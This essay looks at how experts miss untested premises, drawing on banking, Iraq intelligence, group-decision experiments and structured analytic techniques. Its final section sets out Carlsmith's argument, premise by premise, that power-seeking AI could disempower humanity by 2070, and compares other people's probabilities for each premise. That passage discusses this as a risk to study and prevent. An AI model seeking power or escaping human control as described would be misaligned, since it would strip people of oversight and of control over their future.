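The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used "doxa" for what members of a society take so much for granted that they don't see it as an opinion. He contrasted it with the field of opinion, where orthodox and heterodox views compete. Gillian Tett, a *Financial Times* journalist who trained as an anthropologist, applied his ideas to banking. *The doxa of Gillian Tett*, in King's Review, quotes an interview in which she uses the word the other way round, for "the field of accepted debate", and calls what lies outside it "social silences". Both separate what people argue about from what they never discuss.

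Common ground can change during one conversation, whereas Bourdieu meant something that lasts and helps an elite stay in power. In *Silos and silences*, Tett (2010) quotes his remark that the most successful ideological effects require only "a complicitous silence". People may avoid a topic because it is taboo, or just because they find it boring.

Tett thinks boredom kept complex credit out of public debate. In 2004 she compared where banks were most active with what newspapers covered, and found that journalists wrote a great deal about shares and almost nothing about debt and derivatives. She reports that in a search of 116 million articles from January 2000 to July 2007, fewer than 200 mentioned structured investment vehicles, the off-balance-sheet funds where the crisis broke out that summer, and all were in specialist publications. CDOs got 1,710 mentions, nearly all in the specialist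 press. Banks were secretive, but editors also wanted events and colourful people, and the credit business offered few of either.

These counts are good evidence about newspapers but weaker evidence about experts. People in the credit business talked constantly about CDOs. They also discussed the premise behind them, that spreading credit risk among many investors made the banking system safer. The International Monetary Fund endorsed that premise in April 2006. In Bourdieu's terms, the premise was orthodoxy rather than doxa. Claudio Borio and William White at the Bank for International Settlements were among those who criticized it publicly, but few people listened to them.

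Iraq fits Bourdieu's idea of doxa better, even though the subject wasn't boring, because a paper on a disarmed Iraq would have been hard to publish. Doxa is generally hard to test because the evidence for it is that people don't mention something, which is true of most things.

### Groups that discuss what everyone already knows

Psychologists have studied a more specific failure, in which one member of a group knows something important and the others never learn it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good facts, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

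In some groups every member read everything. In the others each member read all of A's bad points but only two of its good ones. Each member got a different two, so the four together knew all eight. The experimenters also held back some of the bad points of A's rivals. In one version they did this so that B would look best to most members, and in another so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. They told all participants that others in their group might have different information.

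| What the members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial facts favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial facts, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion could have corrected the mistake, but it left A with slightly less support. Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to share more facts and discover A's merits, but the split groups did no better. Only seven of the groups with partial facts chose A, and in all seven at least two members had preferred A from the start. In this experiment, arguing over two options did not lead people to a third that both sides had overlooked.

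Part of the reason is probability. Suppose that in a group of four, each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

Later researchers confirmed the basic result. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid participants and gave them all the same goals, but most groups still chose the inferior option and did worse than they would have by guessing. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report Lu, Yuan and McLeod's meta-analysis of 65 such studies. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of its unshared information the group pooled, but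 only 0.25 with the proportion of the discussion spent on that information.

Groups that pool their information can still choose wrongly, because people judge new facts in light of the preferences they came with. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would choose wrongly even if they shared everything they knew. They also cite an experiment in which 40% of groups found the best option when they discussed the facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first.

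At UBS and in the British government, the people making the decisions apparently never received the mortgage analysts' warnings or the training teams' reports on Ukraine, so unlike the experimental groups, they had no chance to discuss them. The experiments are less relevant to Iraq, because some member of an experimental group always has the missing fact, whereas no American analyst knew what Saddam had told a handful of his officials.

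### Premises borrowed from other specialists

No specialist can check everything, so experts take premises from one another, often without the doubts that went with them. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, gives Iraq as an example in an essay reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). One of the agency's weapons analysts acknowledged accepting as "given" the principal analysts' judgment that Iraq had banned weapons. The analyst examined the evidence critically, but expected that there was a case to make for each suspected weapon.

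The best-documented example comes from the agencies that rated mortgage bonds. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew on 87 interviews with people in finance to study how work was divided in the industry. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) describes how the agencies' CDO teams took the ratings of the underlying mortgage bonds from another team. They then needed one more number, the correlation between the bonds, which measures how strongly they tend to fail together.

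Mortgage bonds had defaulted so rarely that Standard & Poor's could not reliably estimate the correlation between their defaults. According to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, the agency chose 0.3 partly because it already used that figure for companies in the same industry, a use for which some people thought it too cautious. Moody's used a similar number.

A simple version of the agencies' models shows how much depended on this choice. Each bond has a hidden score that combines a common factor, such as the state of the economy, with a private one. The bond fails if the score falls below some threshold. For a very large pool,

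P(more than half the bonds fail) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

where p is the chance that any one bond fails, r is the correlation between scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 5%, the results are:

| Correlation | Chance that more than half the bonds fail |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 3.3% |

An interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of lower-rated mortgage bonds unprofitable. Around 2006, CDO specialists at one of the rating agencies estimated the correlation from the underlying mortgages and got about 0.8. One of them called the exercise "a case of intellectual curiosity". The specialists weren't responsible for rating these CDOs at the time and knew their method was crude, so they never wrote up the result.

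Outsiders did attack Standard & Poor's correlations, but they objected to the assumption that companies in different industries had a correlation of zero, not to the 0.3. MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw the effects of the 0.3. The ratings that the CDO teams borrowed were also badly wrong. Standard & Poor's had assumed that a mortgage bond rated BBB had a 0.49% chance of defaulting within three years. By July 2009, 56% of the BBB subprime bonds from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted.

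The agencies earned fees from the banks whose bonds they rated, so they also had a motive for choosing a low correlation. MacKenzie argues that fees do not fully explain the choice, comparing these products with CDO-squareds, which repackaged pieces of corporate CDOs. One team handled both layers of a CDO-squared and examined the original loans, although this made the products less profitable for the banks. The comparison is imperfect because the same check was much harder for mortgage bonds. MacKenzie's interviewees doubted that anyone could fully model all the individual mortgages even after the crisis.

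### Being wrong in company

Economists have shown that it can be rational to keep a doubt to oneself. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents a model in which managers who care about their reputations copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), a set of lecture slides, explains the key assumption that able managers all see part of the same truth, while the others see only random noise. Two managers who agree are therefore more likely to be able ones, even if they turn out to be wrong.

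Suppose, for illustration, that half of all managers are able. The able ones all receive the same signal, which is right 70% of the time, and each of the others receives a separate signal that is right half the time. Two managers make forecasts, and an observer takes each forecast as an honest report of that manager's signal. Once the outcome is known, the observer's estimate of the chance that a given manager is able will be:

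| | The other manager was right | The other manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This manager was right | 64% | 47% |
| This manager was wrong | 20% | 53% |

A manager who speaks second does better by agreeing, which gives 64% rather than 20% if the first manager is right and 53% rather than 47% if the first manager is wrong. In this example, being wrong together looks better than being right alone. That result assumes that able managers always make the same mistakes, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in the model can herd even when able managers' mistakes are uncorrelated, except in degenerate cases. A manager who thinks the first speaker is probably right can still expect to look good by agreeing.

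This explanation requires experts to hide their doubts, and some did. Tett's team received anonymous emails from uneasy bankers in 2006, and an analyst at the Department of Energy later admitted to something similar about Iraq. But most people in mortgage finance seem to have believed what they said. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) found that the average mid-level manager in the business showed no caution when buying and selling their own homes.

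### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1972 to explain disasters in American foreign policy. In his account, members of a close-knit group value agreement so highly that they suppress their doubts and become too confident in a flawed plan. The idea is popular, and *Group Decision Making*, a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, lists the decision to invade Iraq among the examples people have given. But Janis built the theory on case studies, and later experiments have given it only weak and mixed support, without reliably finding that close-knit groups make worse decisions.

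Davis doubts that groupthink explains most intelligence failures. He says cloistered groups exist, but the failures he knew of usually involved many analysts from different offices, a lot of whom liked to argue. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates in 1962, thought that at least a thousand people had contributed in some way to the judgment that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. The agencies that produced the Iraq estimate also argued, and put their disagreements in writing.

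Davis describes how a premise can survive arguments like these. A few months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst argued in a draft paper that the obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to keep it off the agenda. Colleagues each asked for small changes to the part they knew best. After these corrections, a senior reviewer removed most of what was left of the argument from the paper's main conclusions. Davis calls this "tribal think". He uses "no think" for the reluctance to reopen a judgment that took days to negotiate, which is one way a premise becomes settled. Davis admits that these are anecdotes, but they fit the Iraq case better than Janis's theory does.

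### Cases chosen because they failed

A serious objection to all the case studies is that people study them because they ended badly. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so anyone who searches a failed argument for one will find it. That premise will probably be untested, since experts leave most of their premises untested. Once the outcome is known, the mistake also looks obvious, and Davis notes that critics with this hindsight overestimate how well they would have done.

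A made-up example shows how misleading a collection of failures can be. Suppose experts rely on 200 premises and test 50 of them:

| | Held | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Untested | 135 | 15 | 10% |

Tested and untested premises failed at the same rate. A historian who studied only the 20 failures would find that 15 of them, or 75%, involved an untested premise, and could mistake this for a strong argument for testing.

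Studying successes can also change the lesson drawn from failures. From 1983 to 1992 Davis ran a CIA seminar in which analysts presented both. He concluded that an expert's fixed picture of how a country works usually gives satisfactory answers, because events usually go on as before. He compared analysts who rely on such a picture to nuclear power plants, which are excellent for production "in between meltdowns". The habit that misled the Iraq analysts may have served them well most of the time.

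A fair test would start before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers would list the premises behind many forecasts or plans, including the dull ones, and record how much depended on each, how likely it seemed to fail, and whether anyone had tested it. Later, judges who did not know which premises the experts had tested would decide which premises had held. Ideally, the researchers would pick the premises to test at random, because experts otherwise tend to test the ones they already doubt. The researchers would also have to count forecasts that came true even though a premise failed, such as the forecast that the Brookhaven collider would be safe.

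Some existing work meets part of this standard. Stasser and Titus assigned people to groups at random, decided beforehand which candidate the full set of facts favoured, and counted how many groups chose that candidate, but they were studying lost facts, not untested premises. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament fixed their questions in advance and scored both correct and incorrect forecasts, but they asked about outcomes, not the premises behind each forecast. Dewar and colleagues listed the premises of an Army plan in advance, but one plan cannot show whether untested premises fail more often than tested ones.

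Documents written before a failure partly answer the charge of hindsight, because they show that people could have questioned the premises at the time. Rajan gave his warning in 2005, analysts at one bank objected in writing to the historical argument about house prices, and the Estimate itself includes the State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme. But such documents do not remove the problem of selection, because experts also write well-argued warnings about disasters that never happen. For example, the economists who expected the dollar to collapse had data and a plausible argument.

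## How a key assumptions check works, and whether it helps

In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress passed a law requiring American intelligence analysts to use structured analytic techniques. These are step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. In one of them, the key assumptions check, analysts list the premises behind a judgment and question each one. The idea is older than the law and came out of an earlier mistake about Iraq.

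### Linchpin analysis

In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it would need several years to recover from its long war with Iran. According to *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis 2002), Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1993 to 1995, thought that analysts rarely examined this assumption because so many of them held it, and that they did not notice how heavily their conclusion depended on it.

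MacEachin said analysts were competing in a "predictions sweepstake" to decide the final judgment. He wanted them to name the factors, or "linchpins", that would determine the outcome, and to tell readers where the evidence for a linchpin was thin or missing. They also had to look for "triggers", plausible events that could remove a linchpin, and for early signs that the judgment needed revising. This method became known as linchpin analysis. MacEachin also created the CIA's first course in structured techniques, according to *In Memoriam* (Studies in Intelligence, 2021).

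The new doctrine did not reliably change what analysts did. In May 1998 the CIA failed to anticipate India's nuclear tests, even though India's new government had promised them during the election campaign. Two official inquiries again found that analysts and their managers gave too little attention to testing assumptions. In September 2002, a month before the agencies issued their mistaken Estimate on Iraq's weapons, Davis wrote that such testing was "now well established as the doctrinal standard" for CIA analysts.

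### The four steps of the check

The standard instructions are in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual from 2009. A group of analysts takes four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated or unstated, that have to be true for the judgment to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions.
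4. Cut the list down to the premises the judgment cannot do without, and consider what information would show that each one was false.

*Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the manual, lists the questions analysts ask about each premise. They ask how confident they are in it and why, what could undermine it, and whether they have been treating an open question as a fact. They also ask whether it might have been true in the past but is less so now, which could catch a settled premise such as Israel's "Concept" of 1973. Finally, they ask whether the judgment would change significantly if the premise were false, which tests whether it is load-bearing.

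The manual's worked example is the Washington sniper. In October 2002 somebody was shooting people at random around the city, and ten of them died. The police were working on the assumption that the killer was a single white man with military training who drove a white van. They eventually arrested two people, John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo. A key assumptions check would have split the profile into five premises. The probabilities in this table are only illustrative:

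| Premise | Probability | What the police found |
|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | 95% | Both were male |
| The sniper is acting alone | 90% | There were two |
| The sniper is white | 70% | Both were black |
| The sniper has military training | 50% | Muhammad had served in the Army |
| The sniper drives a white van | 50% | They drove a blue Chevrolet |

If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. An officer who ignored anyone who didn't fit the whole profile would have an 85% chance of ignoring the killer. Relying on some premises was also riskier than relying on others. The CIA's manual rates it highly likely that the sniper was male, so the police risked little by not looking for women. But an officer who stopped only white vans would never find a killer in another kind of vehicle.

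The example makes the check look easier than it is. All five premises were already in the profile, so nobody had to discover an unstated one, and the CIA chose the case after the police had solved it. A careful analyst doing the check would probably also have kept the false premise that there was only one sniper, because most serial killers act alone.

### From a list to a plan

Dewar's assumption-based planning begins in much the same way, but planners go on to decide what to do about the premises they have found. It has five steps:

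1. Identify the assumptions in an existing plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds, chosen in advance, that show an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar applies the last three steps to his example of a dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on good weather, so a forecast of rain is a signpost, and the planner can respond by asking for a table indoors. If the planner's car has been unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking a neighbour whether their car will be free on Friday is a hedging action because it helps only if the planner's car breaks down.

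Dewar finds that people think of shaping actions more easily than hedging actions. In a 1993 report, Dewar and his colleagues suggest that this is because hedging requires planners to redo the plan as though the assumption had certainly failed, when its failure is only plausible. They recommend inventing a realistic world in which the assumption has failed and asking what the organization could do now to keep its options open. This makes planners think about P(C|not A), the forecast if the premise fails.

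Hedging can also get around a dispute about probabilities. A precaution is worth taking if

P(not A) × loss avoided > cost of the precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would avoid a loss of $100 million if the premise failed. It is worth taking if the chance of failure is above 2%. Two planners who put that chance at 5% and 30% can therefore agree to take the precaution without agreeing on the chance.

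In 1987 Dewar's team noticed that a draft of the Army's doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable but not certain, and the Army changed the doctrine to address it explicitly. The lead later became more secure, so the failure the Army had prepared for did not happen. That doesn't make the precaution a mistake, but it shows how hard it is to measure the method's benefits.

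### Premortems and devil's advocates

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised another method, the premortem. Before a project starts, the leader asks the team to imagine that they carried out the plan and it failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and the team uses them to improve the plan. Because members begin with the failure, they may discover a premise that nobody would have put on a list. They can also mention doubts without seeming disloyal, since the leader has asked for them.

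In devil's advocacy, one person or team argues against a view that colleagues hold strongly, which can reopen a settled premise. Before the invasion of Iraq, for example, managers could have ordered a devil's advocate to argue that Saddam had disarmed. The advocate needs a view to attack, so this method is less likely to uncover an unstated premise.

Judging only by their procedures, the four methods should reach different kinds of missed premise:

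| Method | Unstated | Settled | Underweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | Only if someone in the group thinks of it | Yes | Partly, because analysts rate their own confidence |
| Assumption-based planning | More often, if outsiders review the list | Yes | Partly, and hedging helps even when the estimate is wrong |
| Premortem | Sometimes, through imagined failures | Sometimes | Yes, though people may overcorrect |
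| Devil's advocacy | Rarely | Yes | Only if the advocate is convincing |

Premises that experts have noticed but given too little weight are the hardest for any of these methods to address. A key assumptions check would have helped Lehman's mortgage analysts little in 2005, because they had already written down the premise about house prices and needed a better estimate of its probability.

### Evidence about what people list

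A method can help people think of more premises, or more ways for a plan to fail, without making their judgments more accurate. Much of the favourable evidence concerns only the premises or failures people list.

The closest look at actual intelligence work comes from RAND. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, read 63 documents and counted those that showed signs of a structured technique:

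| Documents | Number | Used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Longer CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 63 | 18 (29%) |

The documents that used a technique covered a wider range of possible outcomes. Most of the others predicted that current trends would continue. The CIA assessments that did not use a technique generally did not state or question the assumptions behind the consensus view.

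Analysts built one of the CIA assessments around a key assumptions check. They identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, gave the evidence for and against each, and considered what would follow if it were wrong. They also asked whether any of the four had once been correct but no longer was. In an appendix, they recorded how confident they were in each assumption, who disagreed, and how much the conclusion depended on it. Artner and colleagues thought the assessment was effective, but better suited to specialists than to a senior official who wanted a single forecast.

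This is weak evidence that the techniques work. The analysts chose whether to use a technique, so those who did may already have been more open to alternatives. The most common technique in the sample was writing alternative scenarios, and a paper with several scenarios covers more outcomes almost by definition. Artner and colleagues also did not check whether the judgments were accurate. They present the study as a trial run for a larger one and warn against generalising from it.

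The documents also show that analysts can list assumptions without testing them. Many of the National Intelligence Council's products open with a list of key assumptions but offer no alternatives to them. One of its memos relied on a crucial assumption that the RAND reviewers thought was open to challenge, but nobody had weighed the evidence for and against it.

Dewar reports that a typical application of his method uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. Many of these applications were confidential, and he is assessing his own method. His 1993 report says that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan over time can't prove it either without a competing plan for comparison. It proposes judging a method by whether planners find it useful, which is a much easier test to pass because planners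 can find a method useful without making better plans.

The premortem, at least, has been tested in a controlled experiment. In 2010 Beth Veinott and her colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. Collins reports in *The premortem* that the premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then came up with solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

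Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the experiment can't show whether they were, because nobody carried out the flu plan.

Collins also quotes a popular claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The claim refers to an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They studied how many reasons people gave and what kind, not whether the reasons were correct.

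### Evidence about accuracy

Most experiments on accuracy and bias have tested another technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts using it list all the plausible explanations and compare each piece of evidence with each explanation, looking mainly for evidence against an explanation. This could have helped analysts assess Iraq's aluminum tubes.

Artner and colleagues summarise the early experiments, which gave mixed results. In a 2000 study, military intelligence analysts who tested hypotheses in a structured way were much more accurate in one experiment, but the method made little difference in a second. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), a study from the non-profit research organisation Mitre, tested whether the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already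 believes. It did so only for people without a professional background in intelligence.

The Mitre experiment used a more realistic task than most, since earlier researchers had usually given people an abstract problem and a few items of evidence. According to the journal version (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), the participants were professionals, and half had experience of intelligence analysis. But there were few of them, and each worked alone, whereas intelligence agencies also use the technique to get analysts to discuss evidence together.

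Later experiments have been mostly discouraging. In the six that researchers have reviewed together, the technique did little or nothing overall to improve people's judgments and may sometimes have made them worse. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, a 2024 trial by Dhami, Belton and colleagues, tested the technique's standard table, which has a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. People who used the table were no less prone to confirmation bias.

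Stephen Coulthart had reached a more favourable conclusion in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. He evaluated 12 techniques by sampling a literature of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three: the analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. The key assumptions check was not among them. Coulthart also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than searching for evidence against a hypothesis, the step that advocates of analysing competing hypotheses emphasise. He confirmed this in an experiment, but with only 21 students.

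Coulthart's review and RAND's summary, by Artner and colleagues, differ on devil's advocacy. Coulthart found that conflict tends to improve analysis. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily get people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. One of these studies, by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed.

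Both findings could be correct. A devil's advocate can bring up facts a group would otherwise miss, which improves some decisions. But colleagues who know the advocate is playing a role may treat the exercise as a test their view has passed. The second effect is the greater worry for a premise that everyone shares, because nobody in the group really doubts it. A real dissenter would be better, if the agencies have one to appoint.

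Evidence on scenarios raises a problem for every method in which people imagine how things could go wrong. In a 2005 book, Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which experts who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions. He thought that a detailed story makes an outcome seem more likely, so people who imagine many outcomes give too much probability to too many of them.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a government will survive the year. The analyst then imagines four ways it could fall and gives each a 15% chance. The probabilities now add up to 140%, and scaling them back to 100% lowers the chance of survival to 57%. If the government survives, the forecast's squared error is 0.18 instead of 0.04.

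Artner and colleagues note a reply from Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote the standard textbook on structured techniques. Heuer and Pherson say that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several possible futures, not to make predictions. This is a fair defence of scenarios as preparation, but policymakers still have to decide how much to spend preparing for each future, and inflated probabilities can distort that decision.

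Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Tetlock made a broader criticism in 2018, arguing that the designers of these techniques treat biases as errors in one direction, when people can err in both. An analyst who tries to correct overconfidence may end up underconfident. They also point out that the techniques divide one judgment into many small ones, which analysts may make differently. The result can look more rigorous while depending more on who did the work.

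A little arithmetic shows when questioning a premise makes a forecast better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the average squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term, the distance between the forecast and the true probability. Suppose a check lowers an analyst's confidence in a premise from 95% to 75%. This improves the forecast only if the true probability is below 85%, the midpoint. The change would probably have made the forecasts of Lehman's analysts more accurate, but it would have made an analyst who was right to be 95% sure less accurate.

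None of these experiments tested a key assumptions check itself, so there is almost no direct evidence about whether it improves accuracy. Small samples make the negative results on other techniques less conclusive than they look. If a technique raised the share of correct judgments from 60% to 70%, a large gain, researchers would need about 350 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

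Artner and colleagues found in 2014 that no agency was routinely measuring how the techniques affected its work. They recommend experiments in which one group of analysts uses a technique and a similar group doesn't. About a third of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at one agency said they never used the techniques. Analysts often complain that the techniques take too long, but those under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them. Training was more closely related to use.

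### The premises that insiders share

A group that lists its own premises can include only those that a member notices. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a foresight unit in the Canadian government, reports that workshop participants easily come up with many assumptions but struggle to tell which are central. A long list may therefore give a group false confidence that it has covered everything important.

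A premortem does not entirely solve this problem, because people explain an imagined failure with causes they already find plausible. If someone had asked American macroeconomists in 2006 to imagine that the economy had collapsed and explain why, most would probably have blamed the dollar.

Who takes part may matter more than which technique they use. In *The CACHE study* (2008), everyone used software for analysing competing hypotheses, but some worked alone, some in groups with mixed views and some in groups that already agreed. Bias fell substantially among those who worked alone or in mixed groups, but rose among members of like-minded groups, who had started with a similar amount.

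This supports the common advice to bring in outsiders. After the Indian nuclear tests, Admiral David Jeremiah, who led one of the inquiries, recommended that the agencies regularly consult outside experts to counter what he called the "everybody thinks like us" mindset. He wanted specialists in analytic methods as well as in the subject itself. Dewar suggests something easier: giving new readers a list of assumptions and telling them these are all the load-bearing ones the planners could think of. This encourages readers to add an assumption that seems obvious to them. He says planners find some of the most critical implicit assumptions this way.

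Two groups can also make separate lists and use the overlap to estimate how much both have missed. If the groups work independently and every premise is equally easy to notice,

total number of premises ≈ (length of first list × length of second list) / number on both lists

Suppose one group lists 20 premises, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30. The groups have found 25 different premises between them, so about five are still missing. But if the groups think alike and 14 premises are on both lists, the estimated total is about 21, which is the number they have already found. Groups that share blind spots can therefore appear to have found every premise when they have missed some.

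Outsiders can help only if some of them know something the insiders don't, or doubt something the insiders believe. In Ukraine's case, the Western officers who had trained its army met that condition. Such people would have been harder to find for Iraq, because even Saddam's generals had believed he possessed banned weapons. An outsider with excellent sources in Baghdad might still not have questioned that premise.

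## The arguments for and against AI catastrophe, premise by premise

Some outsiders think insiders in the AI safety debate no longer test one of their premises. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio compares going to a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, with going to a service of somebody else's religion. He reports that people who raise doubts in policy meetings first apologise for sounding like sceptics. Others may dismiss as unhelpful anyone who insists that AGI is implausible. If this is typical, people in those meetings treat the arrival of AGI as settled. But Salvaggio is describing events he attended, and people can examine a premise outside conferences. In print, people worried about AI have listed their premises, given each one a probability and argued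 about the results.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seizing power from people. Joseph Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. By an existential catastrophe he means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not everyone dies. His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

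1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them. (65%)
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use. (40%)
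4. Some of these systems, once in use, will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. (65%)
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
6. This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. When Carlsmith tried lower and higher figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

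Other people have put their own numbers on the same premises. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected probabilities from superforecasters. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers extinction the likely result of superintelligent AI, gave quick estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The last two columns of the table show what happens to Carlsmith's 5.1% if he keeps five of his own figures and borrows the sixth:

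| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares | Carlsmith's total with superforecasters' figure | Carlsmith's total with Soares's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.6% | 12.2% |
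| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% | | |

The total depends most on whether power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity. Replacing the estimate for that premise alone changes Carlsmith's result from 0.6% to 12.2%. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that powerful systems would be feasible, that developers would want to build them and that alignment would be hard. They thought catastrophe unlikely because they expected people to prevent or contain the damage.

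They also gave only 40% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this 95%, and admitted he hadn't thought about it very much. The disagreement is partly about values, since someone might expect AI systems to create a good future with no humans in charge. It matters less for policy, because most people would want to prevent an involuntary loss of control whether or not they called it an existential catastrophe.

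Events since 2021 have made the feasibility and incentive premises more likely. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027. If both premises are certain, Carlsmith's other figures give a 9.9% chance of catastrophe. This may still be too low, because when he judged how hard alignment would be, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress, and researchers would have much less time if such AI arrived sooner.

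### Do long chains of premises mislead?

Soares thinks the multi-step form of Carlsmith's argument lowers its estimate of the probability of catastrophe. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of about 50%. Six such steps then give a combined probability of about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Part of the problem is that people don't adjust their estimates enough as they move along the chain, even though the truth of the early premises is evidence about the later ones. Suppose three premises all depend on whether governments and companies are competent, which is equally likely either way. If they are incompetent, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if they are competent, each has a 10% chance. Each premise taken alone then has a 50% chance. Multiplying those three chances gives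 12.5%, but the true chance that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. A careful forecaster would have said 50% for the first premise, 82% for the second given the first, and 89% for the third given both.

A chain also describes only one way of reaching the conclusion, so Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower limit. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or put one into use by accident. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases. He does not count catastrophes in which AI systems never seek power, such as those people cause by misusing AI.

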